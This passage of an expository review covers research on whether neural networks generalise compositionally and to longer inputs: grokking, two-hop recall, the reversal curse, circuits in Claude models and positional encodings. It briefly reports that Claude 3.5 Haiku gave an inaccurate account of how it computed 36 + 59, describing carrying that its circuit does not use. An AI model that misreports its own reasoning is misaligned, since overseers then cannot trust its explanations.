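If coverage is the problem, a larger dataset might solve it, but two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether it does. Redhardt and colleagues used ordinary feedforward networks, which have no attention and no special structure for combining parts. On their module tasks, these networks did better on held-out combinations as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed to reach an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, although they have more room to memorise.

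Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can reproduce a family of M modules to within an error ε with a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M. Memorising every task separately would take exponentially more neurons as tasks combine more modules. Their experiments are therefore some evidence that training tends to find compact solutions, the kind of mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists lacked. Redhardt and colleagues have not proved that training always does so.

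Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used pictures that vary in two properties, such as colour and shape. Each property has n possible values, and each value occurs in k combinations during training, so with n = 3 and k = 2, training includes six of the nine combinations. Networks trained from scratch got nearly 100% right on new pictures of these six, but their accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on the other three. The fall was often uneven, and in every dataset the networks still recognised at least one property fairly well. These were favourable conditions, since the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

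Even with four times as many training pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. However, this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1. If every red object is a circle, every blue one a square and every green one a triangle, the data don't show whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape. The result shows that more pictures can't make up for missing combinations. It doesn't show that the networks are bad at combining parts, because a person would have to guess too. The fall at k = 2 is better evidence of that weakness.

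Training on more values or more combinations helped considerably. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when the training data contained fewer than 10% of the combinations, 60 to 80% when it contained between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most of the datasets when it contained more. Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value would be enough if a network's features for a picture were the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape, and if these vectors were sufficiently independent. The networks came close to having such features only after training on most of the combinations. CLIP and other pretrained networks partly had them, and generalised better than networks trained from scratch, but still imperfectly.

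The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Redhardt and colleagues' extra data consisted of new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues also found to help. The papers still differ on how many combinations a network needs, since Redhardt and colleagues' networks generalised from a much smaller share once there were many possible tasks. This may be partly because the same share can include each component far more often in a larger set of combinations. On a 10 × 10 grid, a quarter of the combinations gives each value only 2.5 partners on average. With 32 modules and 4 per task, there are 35,960 possible sets of modules, and a random 1% of them would include each module about 45 times. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also received a description of each task, whereas Uselis and colleagues' networks had to recognise colours and shapes from pixels.

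In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) tested the effects of variety and quantity separately on language tasks. They added new verbs, and commands using them, to SCAN's training data and kept the number of training steps fixed. With 20 times the data, a small transformer's accuracy on the "jump" test rose from 3.5% to 99.7%, although the added data contained none of the test commands. On the "around right" test, doubling the data raised accuracy from 19.9% to 73.0%, and a dataset of that same doubled size with many more verbs raised it to 96.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorising gets harder with every new verb, while the rule stays the same. On GeoQuery, a set of real geography questions, the gains were small, and having more words but fewer examples of each was slightly worse than doubling the data.

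Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, kept the number of examples fixed and changed only how evenly the verbs occurred. Their commands joined two clauses with "and" or "after". In training, one verb never occurred in a particular clause, and in the test it always did. Entropy measures how varied the verbs in the other clause were:

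H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of training commands with verb v in that clause. With eight verbs, H is 3 if all are equally common and 0 if the same verb always occurs. If the restricted verb takes up half of the commands and the other seven share the rest equally, H is about 2.4. Accuracy rose with H for transformers and for two older kinds of network, none of which had any special structure for combining parts.

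### New combinations that are not new tasks

A network may also succeed on a new combination because it has already learned the same task in another form. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested this with sequences of simple operations on strings of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "mode" returns the most common letter, and "filter" keeps only the vowels. For "banana", filter, then mode, then sort gives "aaa", "a" and "a", while mode, then sort, then filter gives "a" at every step. The two sequences end with the same answer whenever the most common letter is a vowel, but they differ on "pepper", where the first ends with "e" and the second with nothing. Pruthi and colleagues call sequences that compute the same function "composition equivalent". A model trained on one such sequence can answer questions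 about an equivalent one without combining anything.

Pruthi and colleagues used two datasets, each with six operations. In one, every operation was a random substitution of one letter for another, so different sequences of operations almost never computed the same function. The other had the three operations above and three more, including one that moves each letter one place along the alphabet. To find equivalent sequences in this second dataset, they ran every sequence on 1,000 random strings and linked any two that agreed on at least 1% of them. Sequences joined by a chain of links formed a class, and the 720 possible orders of the six operations fell into 14 classes. They could then put whole classes into either training or test, or swap members between the two to control how many test sequences had an equivalent in training.

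Direct models, which give only the final answer, depended almost entirely on these equivalents. In one set of results, accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, 10.0% when half did, 44.9% when 70% did and 78.2% when all did. On letter substitutions, accuracy on untrained sequences was exactly 0% at every length from two to six, although the models were right on at least 90% of new strings for the sequences they had trained on. A larger, 12-layer transformer showed the same pattern. But direct models were almost perfect on the same substitutions when the sequences contained steps that do nothing, which researchers sometimes add to make all sequences the same length. With these steps, "swap, nothing, shift" and "nothing, swap, shift" are different sequences that do the same thing.

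The low threshold of 1% mattered. When Pruthi and colleagues linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, direct models scored 84% on the supposedly unrelated test sequences because many partial equivalents remained. The low threshold also makes the test harsher, since sequences in the same class tend to end with the same operations and keeping a whole class out of training may remove most examples of some endings. Direct models did no better on the letter substitutions, which avoid this problem.

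Models trained to write the result of every step did nearly perfectly on new sequences when training and test came from a random division. They did worse as module coverage shifted, which means that operations occurred in different places in training and test. Pruthi and colleagues measured this with

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σₘ Qⱼ(m) ln(Qⱼ(m) / Pⱼ(m)).

Pⱼ(m) is the share of training sequences with operation m in position j, Qⱼ(m) is the same share for the test sequences, and k is the sequence length. If there are only two operations, and one of them comes first in 10% of the training sequences and 50% of the test sequences, the first position contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, to D. If an operation occurs in some position in the test but never in that position in training, D is infinite.

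At the most extreme setting, the sampling weights for a position favoured some operations over others by 220 to 1 in training, and the test reversed this ratio. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for both step-by-step and direct models. Step-by-step models were less sensitive to D with relative position encodings than with absolute ones. Changes in which operations were adjacent mattered less, and on the letter substitutions they seriously reduced accuracy only when some adjacent pairs were missing from training. Equivalent sequences also encouraged step-by-step models to take shortcuts, so they sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps.

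To see whether this matters for real code, Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. They chose nine functions, each with six different solutions. When four of a function's six solutions were in the training data, the model became much better at predicting the output of the other two. When none were, it improved only slightly. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just recognising names. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since real programs also differ in length and in the libraries they use. The model improved on one function without training on any of its solutions, perhaps because there were similar functions elsewhere in the data. The experiment is small, and the model is much weaker than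 current ones.

### What a fair test has to control

By these standards, several well-known tests measure more than the ability to combine parts. SCAN's "jump" test lacks connected support, so it also tests whether a network assumes that "jump" behaves like "walk". People make such assumptions, so the test is useful for comparing them with networks. In a test of only the ability to combine parts, every part has to occur in training in each position where the test uses it, about as often as in the test and with several different partners. CFQ's method of splitting questions into training and test sets already meets the frequency condition.

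The test combinations must also compute something new. For operations on strings or programs, experimenters can check this by running every sequence on many random inputs and comparing the outputs for partial as well as exact matches. This check matters most for direct models, because a step-by-step model still has to get each step right even when the final answer is familiar. Scoring the intermediate steps as well as the final answer would expose a model that reached the answer by a shortcut.

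To show that variety helps, experimenters need to hold the number of examples and the amount of training fixed, as Wold and colleagues did, because otherwise the effect could come from quantity. It also helps to train a second network on all the combinations, as Koh and colleagues did for satellite images, to check that the task is learnable at all. Experimenters can meet all of these conditions only if they control the training data. If a large language model's training data are unknown, they can still vary the prompt or any further training data, but they can't rule out that the original data contained an equivalent task.

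## What does a transformer learn inside when it generalises?

Two networks with equal test scores may work differently: one may use a lookup table of memorised cases, while the other uses an algorithm that also covers new ones. Some researchers therefore examine a network's weights and internal activity to find out what it has learned.

### An algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on a random 30% (about 3,830) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

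The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low, as one would expect from a lookup table. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It turns each number into an angle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and adds angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

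cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then scores every possible answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when c is the right answer. But with only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. The network uses five values, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too large scores about 1.4.

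To check this account, Nanda and colleagues altered the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. A lookup table would probably be spread over all the frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect it.

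Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track training. At each stage they removed these frequencies from the network's output and measured how well it still did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs it kept improving without them, so it was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs it depended on them more and more, although its test loss hardly changed. Test loss fell suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as the memorised part disappeared. So the algorithm formed gradually, and test loss fell late because the memorised part had been hiding it.

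Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to have caused the change. Both the table and the algorithm fit the training pairs, but the algorithm needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, the networks never generalised on this task. Training can therefore have the preference for compact solutions that connectionists needed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, but here that preference came from an added penalty. With enough training pairs, the networks learned to handle both sets of pairs at about the same time.

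Other networks learn similar solutions that differ in detail. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 on a 113-hour clock. Transformers use far fewer, and changing the training settings can produce a different circuit.

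The test pairs are only mildly new. They come from the same random draw as the training pairs, and each number appears in about 34 training pairs in first place and about 34 in second place. The network therefore saw every number with many partners and had to fill in the missing combinations. It has no input for the number 113, so the experiment can't show whether it would extend the rule to larger numbers. Even so, a table of the training pairs would have been no help with the other 70% of pairs, so the result rules out the claim that networks only ever memorise.

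### Where a two-hop fact is stored

Modular addition needs no knowledge beyond the rule, but most questions also need facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", one must look up that his wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964. This is called a "two-hop" question, and Michelle is the bridge between the two lookups. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer such questions directly. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities.

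They set aside 2,000 of the 40,000 single facts, or 5%. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and many of the two-hop facts that join two of the other 38,000. One test used two-hop facts that also joined two of the 38,000 but were missing from training. The other used two-hop facts that joined two of the set-aside facts. This second test is out of distribution because the network had seen the set-aside facts only singly, though a person who knew them would have no trouble with it.

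The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2% of the first test correctly. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of that test correctly. It still scored zero on the set-aside facts after 2 million steps.

The delay has much the same cause as in modular addition. This experiment had 7.2 two-hop training facts for each of the 38,000 single facts, or about 274,000. A network that memorised everything would have to store these and the 40,000 single facts, while one that did two lookups would need at most 80,000 entries, since it would store each single fact no more than twice. Raising the ratio of two-hop to single facts makes memorising take even more storage, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio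 had no such effect, which fits the finding that variety in the training data matters more than its size.

To find out why the network failed on the set-aside facts, Wang and colleagues traced its computation. They replaced the internal state at one layer and position with the state from a run on a different question, and checked whether the answer changed. They also converted internal states into words, as if each state were the network's final output. Up to layer 5, the network looks up the first fact and stores the bridge entity. Layers 5 to 8 then look up the second fact, so those layers must store a copy of every fact that can come second.

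Training didn't push the network to store the set-aside facts in its upper layers, because recalling a single fact takes only one lookup and none of these facts came second in a training question. When Wang and colleagues checked the set-aside questions, they found the right bridge entity at layer 5, but the upper layers didn't hold the fact needed for the second lookup. The network had learned to do two lookups in a row, but it couldn't do the second on every fact it had stored.

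Comparison questions, such as which of two people is younger, gave a different result. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 invented entities values for 20 attributes and set aside 10% of these facts in the same way. The network again needed training far beyond the point where it fitted the data, but this time it also answered questions about the set-aside facts. Its lower layers look up both people's ages in parallel, and its upper layers compare them. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and all the facts are stored in the lower layers. So whether the transformer was systematic depended on whether a question needed lookups in sequence or in parallel.

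A harder version of the comparison task withheld the values of some entities and gave only a sample of the comparisons between them and the others. The transformer got 99.3% of the test questions right, compared with a third for guessing, and it had worked out most of the withheld values without being trained to. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3%. This is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

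### Sharing weights between layers

If the upper layers can't reach the facts in the lower ones, a possible remedy is to give both the same weights. Wang and colleagues shared parameters between the first four and last four layers, following an earlier design called the Universal Transformer. The network could then use one store of facts for both lookups. It learned to answer two-hop questions about the set-aside facts, though much more slowly than questions about the other facts. A chain of thought should help for a similar reason, because a bridge entity that the model has written down re-enters the network at the bottom layer.

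In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this remedy goes by training weight-sharing transformers on the same kind of data. The networks fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps. The right bridge entity regularly appeared in the middle layers for set-aside questions only about 200,000 steps later, and accuracy on these questions settled only after a million steps. The researchers then added training questions that used the set-aside facts in both first and second place. Networks trained with these questions computed answers in the same way as the earlier ones within 300,000 steps. The researchers conclude that the network establishes its method early, and that the long training afterwards extends the method to rarely used facts.

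They also found that a late rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned the method. When the extra training questions used the set-aside facts only as the second fact, accuracy on the set-aside test still rose late, but the networks reached their answers without the bridge entity appearing in the middle layers.

Next, He and colleagues taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts about the old entities, without showing them any two-hop questions that used those facts. When a new fact came first in a question, networks with the proper circuit could often find the bridge entity and answer immediately. When it came second, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. Networks that had reached high accuracy without the circuit could not combine new facts with old ones in either case.

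The second lookup may fail because it starts from a different form of the entity. In a single-fact question, "Michelle" is an input word, but in a two-hop question the network produces a vector for Michelle partway through. A network that has learned to retrieve a new fact from the word may not be able to retrieve it from the vector. He and colleagues worked only with weight-sharing networks, because ordinary transformers hardly manage the original task. Their result shows that shared weights alone don't let a network use every fact it learns in every role. People do this easily, for example when someone tells them that a friend has moved house.

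### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't. They invented celebrities, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model a little further) on a small set of sentences about them. In some facts the name always came first, and in others the description always did. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that pairing names and descriptions at random kept the models' earlier training data from conflicting with the new facts or contaminating the results. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on questions in each order.

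| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a fact was tested in the reverse order, the model failed to give the right name and assigned it no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also tried larger datasets, 30 different wordings of each fact, other model sizes and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. However, models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. This shows that they can infer "B is A" from "A is B", but fail to do so for facts they learned in training.

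Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child in the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, it was right 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew which facts GPT-4 was trained on in which order, its further training may have discouraged it from discussing private people, and the test included only pairs for which it had already named the parent correctly. However, Llama-1 models without such further training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

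Later work suggests that the usual training objective is partly the cause. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so a sentence that begins with Uriah Hawthorne's name teaches them to predict the description from the name but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks in a text. On one of the reversal tests, GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

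In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping chosen strings such as names intact. This also greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that ordinary training would not solve the reversal curse even on the whole internet, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may occur in only one order.

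These remedies make the reversal curse look more like a gap in training than a fixed limit of neural networks. But they work by training the network in the missing direction, not by getting it to infer one direction from the other, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity requires. Berglund and colleagues' best argument that the reversal curse is a real failure of learning is that ordinary text often gives the same fact in both orders, so a model that learned well from its data would have picked up the pattern.

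### Circuits in deployed models

Small networks are easy to study, but their circuits may differ from those of the models people use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Because single units in such a model often respond to many unrelated things, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features drove which others, then tested the map by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

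In one test, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model then named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". This would not have happened if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. But there were also direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using memorised association and two-step recall at the same time. Its training text must also have mentioned the capital of Texas in many contexts, so this success does not conflict with the failures on facts that a network has seen only in isolation.

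The circuit for 36 + 59 also mixes kinds of computation. One path estimates that the answer is around 92. Another uses a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which the circuit does not use. An algorithm can use small tables for its steps, as this one does, so a network that contains memorised entries may still be following a rule.

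The same feature for adding 6 and 9 turned up in very different texts. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This reuse is some of the best evidence that a deployed model has a general operation, because these texts have almost nothing in common with an arithmetic exercise in wording or subject.

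Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe are the successes. The imitation network leaves part of the model's activity unexplained and takes the model's attention patterns as given. They call their examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some cases but not how often. A circuit for adding two-digit numbers also doesn't show that the model could add twenty-digit numbers. Failure to find a rule is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since the method may have missed it.

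*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a newer method, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method measures how strongly an internal state tends to make the model write each token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts, and describes the state by its highest-scoring tokens. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. As it copied, "nine" appeared among the top tokens in the later layers, and "seven" appeared in even later ones. Neither number was in the text it was copying, so the intermediate result was present inside the model.

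The researchers suggest that models store such results in a common format that many later operations can read. An operation that works on one concept in this format could then work on others too, which would help to explain how a network can be systematic. To test how much the format matters, they asked the model to think of a member of some category, such as a sport, and then replaced parts of that member's internal representation with those of another member. The part in the common format accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. This experiment tests what the model reports, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the common format more broadly, the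 model struggled with complex internal reasoning, though it still wrote fluently. In its basic form, the method can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss an intermediate step that takes several words to name.

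## Why do networks fail on problems longer than their training examples?

A child who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. Networks often fail to extend what they have learned to longer problems, for at least four reasons. The function that a network computes may have the wrong shape far from the training data. The network may not match up the right parts of a long input. Its architecture may not easily express the right procedure. Or it may follow the right procedure but fail because small errors add up. SCAN's test with longer outputs could not separate these causes, partly because it also left whole phrases out of the training data.

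### Straight lines beyond the training data

Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), a function called ReLU. It gives zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. Three such units can approximate x² between 0 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2).

The sum ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. But each unit has only one bend, and after the last bend, at x = 2, the sum is a straight line with a slope of 5. At x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100.

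A ReLU network has a limited number of bends, so its output along any straight line eventually becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, moving directly away from zero. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, so the networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Xu and colleagues also proved the result for very wide two-layer networks, using the same kernel approximation as Lippl and Stachenfeld.

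Networks extended linear functions beyond their training data if that data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some input variables were always positive in training or never varied.

For other functions, a designer can build the curved step into the network. The shortest route from a starting point to a place u, using at most k roads, has length

d(k, u) = min over v of [ d(k − 1, v) + w(v, u) ],

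where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a map. A network that takes the minimum by design has only the addition left to learn, which is a straight-line function, and it worked on larger maps and unfamiliar road lengths. A network that summed over the neighbouring places instead did not. As with the one-digit-at-a-time design for Marcus's copying task, the designer supplied the step that training did not find.

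This cause matters most for networks that receive quantities such as distances or temperatures. A language model receives a large number as a row of familiar digits, so its failures on long additions must have other causes.

### Keeping the digits in columns

When people add on paper, they write one number under the other so that units are below units. A transformer receives all the digits in a single row and has to find which ones have the same place value. The table shows 537 + 268 = 805 with the units first. Researchers often use this order because the carries then run in the same direction as the writing.

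| Digits, units first | 7 | 3 | 5 | + | 8 | 6 | 2 | = | 5 | 0 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Position within the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the ordinary numbering, when a network adds two 3-digit numbers, each digit of the answer comes 4 places after the matching digit of the second number and 8 places after that of the first. For numbers with n digits, these distances are n + 1 and 2(n + 1). A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has only been trained on distances of up to 21 and 42, but 21-digit numbers need 22 and 44. The network may therefore choose the wrong digits to add, even if it adds single digits perfectly.

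How well a network handles longer problems depends on how it represents position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five options on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and copying, mostly training on lengths of up to 20 and testing on lengths of up to 40. All the networks did almost perfectly at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, absolute encodings, which give each position its own vector, did poorly. So did rotary encodings, which most current language models use and which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the position. ALiBi, which lowers attention in proportion to distance, came in the middle. The best explicit method was the relative encoding from the language model T5, which learns one adjustment for each distance up to a limit and a single shared one for all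 distances beyond it.

Networks with no position encoding did as well as T5's method or better. They can work without one because each position receives information only from earlier positions. For example, if a start marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, the average over the first t tokens is 1/t, so the network can work out the position from it.

ALiBi may be poorly suited to addition because a carry can pass through many digits. In 99,999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of both numbers, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a penalty on distance suppresses such long-range connections.

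*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports the opposite ranking, with absolute encodings ahead of none. Its explanation is that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their networks only on early positions, so the vectors for later positions never appeared in training. This suggests that the failure comes from unseen positions rather than from absolute numbering itself. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) supports this. Its method gives short training sequences position numbers drawn at random from a much longer range, and networks trained on lengths of up to 40 then did well on lengths from 41 to 500.

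*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with digit alignment. Its "Abacus" encoding counts digit positions separately within each number, as in the last row of the table, so digits in the same column always share a position vector. During training the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so the network trains on high positions even though the numbers are short.

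In one study, researchers trained 16-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, using a single graphics processor for one day. They counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. On longer numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard design with Abacus encodings was 92.9% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the network reused the same weights in its layers and received the input again at each layer. The networks could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. The previous record was two and a half times.

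These networks had a good procedure for adding digits and lacked only a reliable way to line them up. But the encoding helps because its designers knew that addition works in columns, and a different task may need a different alignment. For example, the relative encoding that did so well on Ontañón and colleagues' addition task failed at writing a sequence twice.

Position may also matter less in large models. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models, each with about a billion weights, on 1,024-token stretches of program code. When they fine-tuned the models on the same tasks in a preliminary test, the choice of position encoding made no difference, since the problems were far shorter than the texts the models had trained on. Unseen positions are therefore an unlikely reason for a language model to fail on a puzzle a few hundred tokens long.

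### Procedures that work at every length

Even with good position encodings, transformers generalise to longer problems much better on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that the difference depends on whether the task can be solved by a short program in the RASP-L language. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can either change each item in a sequence separately or combine items in a way that imitates attention. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how often it can repeat an operation.

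On this conjecture, a transformer trained until it has mastered its training distribution will probably handle longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the procedure.
- The training data rule out any shorter program that gives the right answers in training but not elsewhere.

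Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step, a program for this looks at the two given numbers and the last number written. It writes the first given number if nothing has been written yet, stops if the last number equals the second given number, and otherwise adds one. The same program works for a count of any length. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on counts of up to 50 numbers, and the networks did almost perfectly on counts of 100. The training data contained every number up to 155, so no number was new, and each training text held several counts in a row, which gave the networks practice at later positions. If every training count had contained exactly five numbers, the rule "write five numbers" would also have fitted the data, and the third condition would have failed.

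Parity is the task of deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The obvious method is a loop that goes through the row and switches its answer at every 1. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) notes that parity over a whole input has no short program in RASP-L, a programming language designed to model what transformers can compute. Zhou and colleagues got transformers to solve parity on rows longer than those in training by changing the format of the input and of the written steps until a short program existed. Writing down intermediate results can supply the missing loop, but the format has to suit the task. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, of the mathematical and reasoning tasks they tested, written steps helped only with addition.

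*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which transformers copied strings longer than those they had trained on if no token occurred twice, but failed if tokens repeated. One simple way to copy a string is to look up the most recently written token in the original and write the token that follows it. This works at any length if every token is different, as in "d a c b". It fails on "a b a c", because the token after "a" could be "b" or "c".

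Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. This would be another preference for compact solutions, like the one that weight decay produced in modular addition. Here a solution is compact if it takes few of the transformer's own operations, so a rule that people find very simple, such as switching the answer at every 1, can be complicated for a transformer.

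The conjecture has two weak points. First, the researchers classed a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it, but one may still exist. Second, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn: a large network starts out mixing many computations chaotically and may not find the right one. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* mentions a partial proof covering a restricted class of tasks.

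### Multiplication and subgraph matching

Multiplying two long numbers is harder than adding them because the work grows with the square of the length. Calculating 47 × 89 takes 4 products of single digits, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) represents such a problem as a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and arrows showing which results are used to compute others. McLeish and colleagues report that in this work GPT-3 had difficulty with multiplication even after fine-tuning on it. GPT-4 struggled to reach high accuracy even on in-distribution problems and even when it wrote out its steps.

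Dziri and colleagues proposed that transformers solve such problems by subgraph matching, in which the network recognises fragments of the computation from training and assembles an answer from them instead of working through every step. For example, the last digit of 47 × 89 must be 3, because 7 × 9 = 63, and the answer must be a little under 50 × 90 = 4,500. Someone who knew only these two fragments would get the approximate size and the last digit of 4,183 right but would have to guess the digits in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59 relies on the same two kinds of fragment, which are enough for two-digit addition.

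Subgraph matching would explain why accuracy drops as problems grow, since a larger graph is less likely to consist of familiar fragments. But it does not describe all transformers, because the counting networks learned a procedure that kept working on inputs much longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues also cite a study in which small transformers learned multiplication at the trained sizes once their written steps were detailed enough. These old GPT models may therefore have failed as much because of how they had learned to write out a multiplication as because of a limit of the architecture.

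### How small errors add up

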